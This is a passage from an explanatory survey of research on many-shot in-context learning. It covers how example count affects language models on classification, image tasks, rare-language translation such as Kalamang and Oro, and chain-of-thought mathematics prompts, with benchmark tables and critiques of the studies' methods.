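| Clinic-150 (requests on many subjects) | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 1,000 |

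Between 10 and 1,000 examples, the long version gained 36.8 points on average and as much as 50.8 on one dataset. The curves rose and then levelled off, with no significant decline. The researchers let the models output only valid labels, so the gains must reflect better choices among those labels.

Longer prompts also made the answers less sensitive to the order of the examples. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But order could still matter with long prompts. Grouping 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label lowered the score of a 32,000-token version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points.

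Developers could use the same examples for fine-tuning instead. On Clinic-150, neither of the two fine-tuning methods that Bertsch and colleagues tried ever beat prompting with the same number of examples, even though the team chose the best fine-tuned version by its test score. On most datasets, full fine-tuning beat prompting only with far more examples than a prompt could hold.

### Why many labels call for many examples

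Part of the pattern in the table is simple probability. If a dataset has L equally common labels and the prompt contains k random examples, the chance that the right label appears at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/L)ᵏ

| Examples | 6 labels | 77 labels | 151 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 12% | 6% |
| 100 | over 99% | 73% | 49% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Ten examples usually don't include the correct label for a Clinic-150 request. But on Banking-77, a few hundred examples cover nearly every label, and the long version of Llama 2 kept improving up to about 750. A model that understands the label names still has to learn the boundaries between categories. The phrase "pending card payment" is clear enough, but a query about a slow payment might fit several of the 77 categories, and the people who built the dataset decided which one was right. A model can't learn that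 decision in pretraining unless the training text included the dataset, which is possible because Banking-77 has been public since 2020.

To test whether the number of labels was responsible, Bertsch and colleagues deleted a random half of the labels along with their examples. The performance of the long version of Llama 2 then levelled off with 23% of its prompt filled on Clinic-150, down from 50%, and 29% on Banking-77, down from 43%. On TREC-fine and NLU, it levelled off slightly later than before, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation.

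Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, needed less help. The team gave them between 50 and 3,000 Clinic-150 examples, this time without restricting the output. Accuracy levelled off fairly early, while the number of invalid labels kept falling. At least some of the improvement came from learning the permitted labels, which could instead be listed in the prompt.

### Photographs, X-rays and satellite images

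Jiang and colleagues' 2024 study of images included ten classification datasets. On nine of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples. GPT-4o's gains were less regular, and on many datasets its score fell sharply after the first examples and then rose above its starting point.

The researchers summarised each curve with a straight line that starts at the zero-shot score:

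score(N) ≈ zero-shot score + E · log₁₀(N + 1)

Here N is the number of examples and E is roughly the number of points gained each time N grows tenfold. Four of the datasets give a sense of the range:

| Task | Categories | GPT-4o, no examples | Best | E | Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | Best | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease from photographs | 7 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 5.9 | 33.3 | 56.5 | 6.9 |
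| Eye disease from retinal images | 4 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 0.3 | 25.8 | 55.0 | 7.6 |
| Breeds of pet | 35 | 83.1 | 94.1 | −3.7 | 85.3 | 97.4 | 4.3 |
| Whether a drug binds to its target | 2 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 2.0 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 2.0 |

On pets, GPT-4o's best score is 11 points above its zero-shot score, but its E is negative because it scored lower at other points along the curve. A column of best scores hides such dips and slightly overstates the models' performance, since it uses the most favourable number of examples.

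Gemini's result on eye disease is the most interesting for judging pretraining. Without examples, it scored 25.8%, about what guessing among four equally common diseases would give. The disease names must have appeared in its training data, but it couldn't match them to these images. Several hundred labelled images raised its score to 55%. On drug binding, hundreds of examples didn't help. That task has only two labels, so with 200 test images, a score of 55% is hard to tell from guessing. Even a two-label task is hard to learn from examples if the model can't find the feature that separates the labels.

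Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision with 11 billion weights and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from the examples. So when more examples don't improve a model's performance, the reason may be that the model uses long prompts poorly rather than anything about the task.

### Flat and falling curves

The three tests on which GPT-4.1 gained nothing from many examples in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* were two sets of mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 86.3% with 8 examples to 82.3% with 400 on the harder mathematics set, and barely changed on GPQA, from 57.1% to 56.7% with 250. The examples included worked solutions, but a few hundred solved problems can't cover all of school mathematics, let alone graduate science, so a model has to answer mostly from its weights.

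Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, a paper from May 2026, reported falls in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of the science questions in OpenBookQA correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512. If the researchers used the standard test set of 500 questions, that drop is only 15 questions. A clearer decline came on QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B:

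| Examples | 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20.3% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |

QNLI has two equally common answers, so random guessing would score 50%. A zero-shot score of 20.3% means that the model was often writing something other than a valid label, and much of the early rise probably came from learning to write valid ones. The later fall of 11 points is harder to explain. Ou and colleagues attribute it to interference from too many examples, but their curves don't show what kind of mistakes the model made.

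They also found that Llama-3.2-3B answered only 23% of TriviaQA's questions correctly with 1,024 examples. As with GPT-3 on trivia questions, the examples mostly help a model produce facts it has already stored, and a model with 3 billion weights has probably not stored most of the answers.

The contrast is clearest within a single model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, gave Qwen2.5-72B 128 and then 1,024 random examples of four tasks:

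| Task | 128 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 61.6 | 55.1 |
| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest ending | 86.6 | 77.6 |
| Break: split a question into steps in a set notation | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| SMCalFlow: turn a calendar request into a program | 38.2 | 52.7 |

SMCalFlow's programs use commands with names like "FindEventWrapperWithDefaults", which a model can hardly guess, so each additional example may show it a new one. MNLI has only three possible answers, which a handful of examples can show. Judging whether one sentence follows from another depends on an understanding of English that the model gained in pretraining, so further examples add little.

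Other research on the same kind of task found similar results with far fewer examples. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights on MNLI, QNLI and a set of science sentences. They compared the probabilities of the permitted labels instead of letting the models write, so formatting errors can't explain the results. Most scores changed little as examples were added. Llama 3.1 8B did best with a single example on all three tests, while Gemma 2 9B's F1 score on MNLI (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.799 with no examples to 0.809 with 15.

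Phi-4-mini was the exception. It scored 0.508 on MNLI with no examples, and with only a few it gave nearly every item the same answer. With 15 examples it reached 0.806, almost level with Gemma. Dikaios and colleagues conclude that a few good examples are usually enough, but they stopped at 15, so their results don't show whether hundreds would help.

### Learning a category or finding a match

A model could improve with more examples without learning anything general about the categories. Suppose a customer writes "I think someone stole my card." With ten random examples in the prompt, none is likely to resemble this message. With a thousand, one of them may be "My card has been stolen", and the model only has to copy its label.

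Bertsch and colleagues tested this by using a program to pick examples that shared words with each question. On Banking-77, the original Llama 2 scored 93.2% with its best set of roughly a hundred matched examples, compared with 56.4% for random ones. The long version reached 88.1% with as many as 1,750 random examples. The advantage of matching shrank from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500, as we would expect if a long random list tends to include a close match.

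The models were good at finding exact matches. When the team put the test items themselves into the prompt with their labels, the Llama 2 models gave the right label about 98% of the time with 250 examples. But the comparison doesn't include a baseline program that copies the label of the most similar example, so we can't tell how much the language model adds.

The team also restricted which examples the model could use while processing the list. Normally it can use all the earlier examples when processing each new one, which would let it build up a picture of the categories. The researchers divided 500 Banking-77 examples into blocks of 50 and, for each block, let the model use only that block, the two before it and the first block of the prompt. The model could still use everything when processing the final question. Accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%, so the model didn't need to compare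 every example with every other. Bertsch and colleagues concluded that long prompts help mainly because they give the model more examples to choose from.

The restriction still let an example near the end draw on almost 200 others. When the blocks held fewer than ten examples, accuracy fell nearly to zero. Sorting the examples by label also lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on Clinic-150, which should not happen if the model simply looks for the closest match. The models seem to need examples with different labels close together to work out what distinguishes the labels.

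### Similar examples and random ones

Random examples sometimes helped Gemini when examples similar to the input didn't. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. On the 50-label version of TREC, choosing similar examples helped a great deal, but the gain stopped growing at about 50 examples, while random examples kept raising the score. On a test of choosing the right software tool, similar examples gave almost no improvement over using no examples. Random ones did help, which is hard to explain if the models only look for a match. Perhaps a varied set gives the models a better idea of the full range of tools.

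The researchers then combined the two, using 20 similar examples for each question and a fixed random set for the rest. The mixture matched or beat similar examples alone. Even with only 100 examples in total, replacing some of them with second copies of the examples closest to the question raised scores by about 3% to 6% over using each example once. The copies contained no new information, so their benefit must have come from drawing the model's attention to the relevant examples.

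A fixed set of well-chosen examples can also beat a random set, even though the examples aren't matched to each question. Zhang and colleagues chose examples whose combined effect on training a small model was closest to that of the whole training set. On MNLI, 128 such examples gave Qwen2.5-72B 77.3%, compared with 61.6% for random ones. The chosen set also had a more even mix of labels, which may account for some of the difference. With 1,024 chosen examples, the score dropped to 58.9%, so careful selection didn't prevent the decline.

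As Ou and colleagues describe it, a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues distinguished tasks that need only the examples most similar to the question from tasks that need information from all of them. Models coped with 64,000 tokens on the first kind, but some got worse at 16,000 on the second. If that is right, performance may keep improving with more examples because the model needs only a small part of the prompt.

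### A written summary in place of the examples

If most of the benefit comes from a few well-placed examples, a researcher should be able to discard the rest. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* cites a 2025 finding by Wan and colleagues that a small number of influential examples could match a full many-shot prompt. The paper's own experiment removed nearly all the examples and kept a summary.

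They gave GPT-4.1 100 or 150 solved examples of a task and asked it to write notes on the difficult ones, as a student might before an exam. For each test question, the model then saw only these notes and two examples to show the format. The eight tasks included spotting errors in translations, sorting words and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The table gives average accuracy:

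| Prompt | Accuracy | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 random examples | 87.1 | 2,334 |
| 8 examples with similar words | 86.9 | 2,024 |
| 8 examples with similar meaning | 89.1 | 2,294 |
| Written summary and 2 examples | 90.0 | 2,036 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0 | 42,461 |

The summary kept 2.9 of the 3.9 points that the long prompt added, with about a twentieth of the tokens. A summary can't contain a close match for every question, so much of what the examples supplied on these tasks must have been general enough to put into words. The same summaries also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on most of the tasks where many examples had helped, so the useful information was in the text and not only in the state of the model that wrote it.

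The researchers picked these eight tasks because a long prompt had beaten a short one by more than a point in a trial run, so the result doesn't apply to tasks in general. They also didn't test any task with 151 labels, where a page of notes might not be enough to explain every boundary between labels.

One of the eight tasks shows how pretraining can interfere with such a summary. The model has to say which person a pronoun refers to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence doesn't settle it. GPT-4.1's notes included advice to use common sense, so it kept picking the more likely person when the right answer was "ambiguous". After the researchers deleted that advice and told the model not to use outside knowledge, its score rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. They suspect that rules that go against common sense are particularly hard for a model to extract from examples, because pretraining has reinforced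 the opposite habit.

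## Translating languages that are rare in the training text

GPT-3 needed little more than one example to translate from Romanian, which it had learned in pretraining. A model can't have learned much of a language that people rarely write down. If its translations improve when researchers add sentences or a dictionary to the prompt, most of the improvement must come from the prompt. Similarly, the model trained on text from before 1931 must have learned Python from the demonstrations.

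The zero-shot score starts near the floor, but the floor isn't zero. Researchers usually score these translations with chrF, which counts the runs of one to six characters that a translation shares with a reference. Let P be the share of the translation's runs that occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths, and R the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation. Then

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

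A translation that matched all the individual letters in the reference but no sequences of two or more would have P = R = 1/6 and score about 17. Text unrelated to the reference can therefore score in the teens. A variant called chrF++ also counts words and pairs of words, and tends to give scores a few points lower.

### One grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with "virtually no web presence" (*Cartridges*, 2025). The linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of it in 2022, and *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses that grammar to test translation. A model receives the book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and has to translate 50 new sentences in each direction.

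The models of 2023 couldn't read the whole book at once, so Tanzer's team gave them selected parts. In 2024, Google put the whole book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, a person who didn't speak Kalamang did the same task with the same materials. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, report these scores and add their own for GPT-4.1. All are chrF scores for English to Kalamang:

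| Translator | Materials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 17.4 |
| Best model in the 2023 study | Parts of the book, with the other materials | 45.8 |
| Person | All | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | 59.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | All | 58.2 |

Without the materials, GPT-4.1 got a score that unrelated text could also get. The materials raised its score by about 41 points, which is strong evidence that the model learned something new from the prompt.

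The comparison with the person is much weaker. Shaw's team estimated that its own 58.2 could be off by about 3 points either way, so Gemini's 2.1-point lead is closer to a tie. Aycock, Stap and colleagues add in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that the test sentences are short and easy, and that the person may have learned from some of them while translating others.

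Scores were much lower on harder sentences. Shaw and colleagues wrote new English sentences, such as one about wearing safety glasses to cut long grass, and had native speakers translate them into Kanuri, a Central African language with millions of speakers but few digital texts. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with a dictionary and 2,001 sentence pairs, and 13.6 without them. A linguist using the grammar book and dictionary scored 19.3.

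### Example sentences against explanations

A grammar book contains many translated examples, so a model could do well with it without using a single rule. Aycock's team split the Kalamang book into its translated examples and its explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores are chrF++, and the team combined the two sets of 50 test sentences:

| Prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Words in the materials |
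|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 | 29,400 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 | 113,400 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but for translation into English they worked as well alone as the whole book did. The explanations alone still roughly doubled the zero-shot scores. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because a prompt's score rose almost linearly with the share of the test's distinct words it contained. The explanations mention many Kalamang words in passing, so they also supply vocabulary, though less efficiently than a dictionary would.

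The team mainly reports that the explanations raise the score by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lower it by 0.3 for translation into English. The 0.7 is the difference between the whole book and the examples alone, in the layout that worked best for that direction, which marks the literal meaning of each word. In the table, the explanations add 3.6 points into Kalamang, or 3.0 when both prompts also have the word list and extra pairs. The explanations may therefore help a little when the model writes Kalamang, though a gap of this size is hard to distinguish from chance on 100 sentences.

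Other researchers also found that grammar helped least. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to translate other languages using such materials, rewarding it for higher chrF scores. With all the materials, it then scored 34.6 on English to Kalamang. Matching runs scored 33.2 without the grammar passages, 27.3 without the sentence pairs, 26.3 without the dictionary, and 17.0 with no materials. However, each prompt contained only two short grammar passages, which may not have covered what a given sentence needed.

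Models can apply grammatical rules if the rules are exact and there aren't too many. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages, so the words could not have appeared in training, and gave models a grammar whose rules each describe both languages. For English and Japanese, one rule would put the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, and others would pair "the box" with "hako wo". GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language needs.

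Petty and colleagues present this as evidence against Aycock's conclusion, but the two results are compatible because the invented grammars list every word with its translation and state each rule in formal notation. Visser wrote the Kalamang book to describe the language to other linguists, so a model has to work out from the prose how to translate a particular sentence.

The invented languages also allowed exact checking of every translation. Overlap-based scores, including chrF++, made the models look considerably better than the share of fully correct translations did. The Kalamang scores probably also overstate how well the models translate.

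### From one example to a thousand

The Kalamang tests compare kinds of material more than numbers of examples. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, drew full shot curves for ten rare languages, with up to 1,000 random sentence pairs. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's chrF++ scores from English into four of them:

| Examples | Tamazight (Morocco) | Oro (Nigeria) | Ladin (Italy) | Mauritian Creole |
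|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 38.9 | 55.4 |
| 1 | 27.2 | 17.7 | 39.4 | 56.8 |
| 10 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 45.5 | 58.7 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 35.0 | 49.3 | 59.8 |
| 1,000 | 38.2 | 42.9 | 53.9 | 60.8 |

Tamazight has the lowest zero-shot score, but the researchers found valid Tamazight in Gemini's output. It was written in the Latin alphabet, while the reference translations use Tifinagh. One example was enough to make Gemini switch to Tifinagh. So even for a rare language, a very low score can mean that the model can write some of the language but is using the wrong form.

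Oro behaves more like a language that the model learns from the prompt. Its score rose 4.1 points with the first example and another 25.2 points with later ones. A native speaker rated translations of one sentence about an oil spill and gave 0 out of 100 to those made with one and ten examples. The version with one example appears to be in Igbo, a far more widely written Nigerian language. The translation made with 100 examples was adequate. The chrF++ scores were rising well before the translation became adequate, so the early gains may reflect spelling that looks right more than usable translation.

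As in classification, the choice of examples mattered. Fifty pairs whose English side resembled the sentence to be translated scored about as well as 250 random pairs. Bible verses helped much less than encyclopedia sentences, which were closer to the test sentences. With 1,000 examples, Gemini scored 25.3 on Oro using Bible verses. On Efik, another Nigerian language, it scored almost the same with either source (35.4 and 35.9).

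The open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, handled long prompts less well. Llama's score on Oro rose to 28.8 with 500 examples but fell to 25.6 with 1,000.

### Prompts of up to a million tokens

*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, February 2026) went much further, with prompts containing from 128 to about a million tokens of examples. It tested Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, on two models built to read a million tokens: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and an 8-billion-weight version of Llama called Nemotron. The four kinds of examples were ordinary web text in Javanese or Sundanese only, instructions with answers in Javanese or Sundanese only, sentences paired with English, and sentences paired with Indonesian.

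These are the chrF++ scores from English into Javanese, multiplied by 100 to match the tables above:

| Examples | Qwen: none → best | Tokens at best | Nemotron: none → best | Tokens at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 29.8 → 30.0 | 262,000 | 35.9 → 37.5 | 2,000 |
| Instructions and answers | 29.7 → 30.2 | 16,000 | 36.0 → 38.9 | 16,000 |
| Pairs with English | 29.8 → 32.5 | 65,000 | 35.8 → 39.9 | 32,000 |
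| Pairs with Indonesian | 29.8 → 32.4 | 131,000 | 35.9 → 39.5 | 65,000 |

Translation scores rise a little, flatten and then fall as the prompt gets longer. The gain averaged about 4 points across the languages and directions. Salim and colleagues say the scores flatten at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, although 13 of Qwen's 16 best scores came at 131,000 or 262,000. These results are consistent if the curve is almost level over that stretch, because small random differences would then decide where the peak falls.

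Scores fell when the examples filled between half and all of the model's context window. Some of Qwen's scores dropped to their zero-shot level or below, and its answers suddenly became much longer, so it seems to have stopped handling the prompt properly. Nemotron's scores fell less sharply.

These gains are far smaller than Oro's, partly because of the languages. Both models could already translate Javanese and Sundanese somewhat, with zero-shot scores between 30 and 49, which left less room for the examples to help. Salim's team also deliberately took its examples from different sources than the test sentences, because people who need a translator for a rare language seldom have matching text. Lu's examples and test sentences came from the same collection. Salim's models were also small, so larger ones may make better use of a million tokens.

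### What pretraining still supplies

A model translating into English from a language absent from its training text can still use the English it learned in training. Šnajdr's team asked its trained model to translate a Kalamang sentence that means "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong". Without reference materials, the model wrote "Nina Ruslan speaks a strong word", which is grammatical and has the right name but the wrong meaning. When the prompt included a dictionary and sentence pairs, it gave the reference translation exactly. The prompt supplied the meanings of the words, but the ability to form an English sentence came from training on English.

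A model lacks this help when it has to translate into the rare language. In Shaw's Kanuri experiment, native speakers compared GPT-4.1's translations with those of other native speakers, without knowing which was which. On a scale where 100 means the judges had no preference, GPT-4.1 scored at most 15 for how natural its Kanuri sounded. It scored up to 35 for meaning, which judges assessed after a native speaker had translated the Kanuri back into English.

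A general skill in translation also carries over to rare languages. Aycock and colleagues took NLLB, a model with 1.3 billion weights that Meta had trained to translate between 200 languages, and fine-tuned it for about an hour on the Kalamang book's 1,200 or so example sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as the 34.4 Gemini scored when given the whole book. That many sentences would be far too few to train a translator from scratch.

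A related language helps most when it is very close to the target language. Šnajdr and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of languages that included several varieties of Romansh, which is spoken in Switzerland. With no materials in the prompt, the model's score for translating two other varieties into German rose from 24.1 to 42.4. On Kalamang, which has no relative in the mixture, the score stayed near the floor (14.7 before the same training and 13.6 after). Similarly, pretraining on French probably explains Mauritian Creole's high starting score, since most of its vocabulary comes from French. Using a related language in the prompt made less difference, as Salim's Indonesian pairs did no better than the English ones for translation into Javanese.

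A model's familiarity with the alphabet also matters. The words of the invented languages were equally new to GPT-5 in every alphabet, but it translated into them best when they used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic, worse still with Hebrew, and very badly with Hebrew that included vowel marks.

A model may also know more of a rare language than researchers assume. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested this with Manchu, the language of China's last imperial dynasty, by replacing its letters according to a fixed code, so that "amban" became "encep". A model could then use only the information in the prompt to translate the coded words. Scores fell for every model, so all of them had seen some Manchu in pretraining, but the drop was small for all except DeepSeek-V3. Most of the models therefore relied mainly on the prompt for their Manchu.

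## Worked solutions and reasoning models

In translation, an example gives a model words it may lack. An example in mathematics could instead show it a way of working, but only if the example includes the steps. Researchers call such an example a chain-of-thought example:

| Question in the prompt | Ordinary example | Chain-of-thought example |
|---|---|---|
| A baker has 12 rolls, sells 7 and bakes 6 more. How many rolls are there now? | 11 | Selling 7 of the 12 rolls leaves 5. Baking 6 more makes 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |

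After a few examples like this, a large model usually writes out steps for the new problem too. This helps because each step becomes part of the model's input, so it can use the 5 to work out the 11.

Jason Wei and other researchers at Google described the technique in January 2022. It raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The examples seemed to have taught PaLM how to reason through a problem, but Wei's team didn't report how well it did without examples.

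### One sentence in place of eight examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ran the missing comparison. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to get a final answer. These are the percentages of correct answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. MultiArith is an easier set of arithmetic problems:

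| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 2 examples with steps | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| 8 examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On both MultiArith and GSM8K, adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" produced about four-fifths of the gain from eight worked solutions. The model could already reason in steps and mostly needed a cue to do so. The cue had to make sense, though. With "Don't think. Just feel.", the model scored 18.8% on MultiArith, about the same as with no cue.

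OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so its reasoning could have come from post-training. But the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", also raised the score of PaLM, a base model, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Small models gained little from it. Much of the ability in large models must therefore have come from pretraining.

Developers gradually stopped relying on worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, presents them as a stage that instructions to reason later replaced. In 2022, however, eight worked solutions still raised GSM8K scores by 8 points more than an instruction to reason did.

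### Stronger models and a scoring error

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether that advantage held in newer models. They used instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion weights on GSM8K and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, so the tests measured what the examples added to that instruction.

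They first found an error in the software that many researchers use to score GSM8K. The prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, but the software ignored the box and took the last number in the output. If a model boxed 18 and then wrote that this was 3 more than 15, the software would record 15. Models given examples tended to copy the examples' layout and end on the answer, so the error mostly lowered the zero-shot scores.

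Cheng's team changed the software to read the number in the box, and the zero-shot score rose above all the others. That comparison was uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot score. In later tests they applied the correction to every prompt, and eight examples did about as well as none or slightly worse, whichever of seven methods the team used to choose them. The few gains on GSM8K from using other numbers of examples were around 0.2 points, or about three problems out of 1,319.

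Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, two stronger models, worked better as examples than ordinary solutions but seldom beat using no examples. The exceptions were weak or older models. Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B, both from 2023, improved clearly with examples, while the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any. Its training seems to have made up for its much smaller size.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. A model that ignored the examples would have made the same mistakes each time, so the examples did change its answers, fixing about as many as they spoiled. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that strong models largely ignore the examples, which was based partly on the finding that replacing half of the tokens in them with "XXX" hardly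 changed the scores.

### Who writes the solutions

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (August 2026), Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues found a larger drop in scores. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GSM8K and averaged each score over ten runs. One of the models was Mathstral, which the French company Mistral trained for mathematics.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
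|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| 8 solutions from the dataset | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| 8 solutions by the model itself | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| 8 solutions by the model itself, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

Mathstral's score fell by almost 11 points when its prompt included eight solutions from GSM8K, but by only half a point when it included eight solutions Mathstral had written itself. The problems came from the same set, so most of the larger drop must have come from the way GSM8K's solutions were written. They are short and end in an unusual format, and Pushkin and colleagues think that copying this style distracts a model from the problem.

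They call Mathstral and Qwen2.5 "reasoning-specialized", but unlike the models most people now call reasoning models, neither writes a long, separate stretch of reasoning before its answer. They also overstate how much dataset examples hurt Qwen2.5. The text gives its best score with those examples as 83.4%, but their table includes an 87.6%, only a point below the zero-shot score.

Llama 3.1 still needed to be prompted to think before answering. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it first gave a wrong answer of 16 litres, then worked out the correct 15, then returned to 16. The instruction to think first raised its score by 14 points.

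The same study shows how a shot curve can rise without any improvement in reasoning. These are two ways of scoring the same Qwen2.5 solutions:

| Dataset examples in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program looks for the answer in the dataset's format | 3.0 | 14.7 | 52.8 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| A second prompt asks the model for its final number | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 84.5 |

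The steady improvement in the first row came from Qwen2.5 learning where to put the answer. The share of outputs without a readable answer fell from 96.5% to 4.6%, while the model's mathematics stayed the same or got slightly worse.

### Examples for models that think first

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompts consistently lower the performance of DeepSeek's reasoning model and advises users to describe the problem without examples.

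In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Qwen3 family and smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. To give examples the best chance of helping, they searched a large collection for the problems most similar to each question and put R1's solutions to them in the prompt. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The drops were smaller on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

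The examples seem to have misled the models by looking too much like the question. In one AIME problem, people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs, and nobody may have a neighbour on both sides. In the example, no two people could sit next to each other, and the model applied that stricter rule to the new problem.

Wang and colleagues did get some benefit from the examples by turning them into advice. The model first compared the example problem with the new one and noted which methods carried over, then solved the new one without seeing the example's solution. This raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on AIME from 50.0% to 54.0%. Taking the most common answer from three ordinary attempts gave 51.3%, so the advice was only 2.7 points better, less than the 3.3 points one AIME problem is worth.

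Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, seem to contradict all this. They tested several of the same DeepSeek models on the 2024 AIME with up to five worked solutions:

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 6.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| 14 billion | 6.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| 32 billion | 10.0 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

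Ge and colleagues' zero-shot scores are suspiciously low. Wang's team tested the two smaller models without examples on the following year's competition and measured 42.0% and 50.0%. Ge and colleagues had used a bare "Question:" and "Answer:" layout, and the models often got stuck rechecking their work. The 32-billion-parameter model rechecked its work an average of 414 times per problem without examples and 2.6 times with five.

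Another model in the study, based on Llama, had a prompt with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, which is closer to a conversation. It scored 36.7% without examples and 23.3% with five. So the large gains in the table probably come from examples making up for a prompt that didn't work. Where the zero-shot prompt worked better, examples lowered the score on this test.

### From 16 solutions to 128

All of these studies used 16 examples or fewer. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested up to 128 worked solutions. As examples were added, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved. Models without a reasoning mode, including Llama 3.3 70B, were unstable on mathematics and often got worse, although the smaller ones improved steadily on classification.

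Chung and colleagues describe a similar rise for the Qwen3 models, but the individual scores are less regular. These are percentages of correct answers with solutions from the datasets, on geometry and number theory from MATH and on questions about detective novels:

| Test | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
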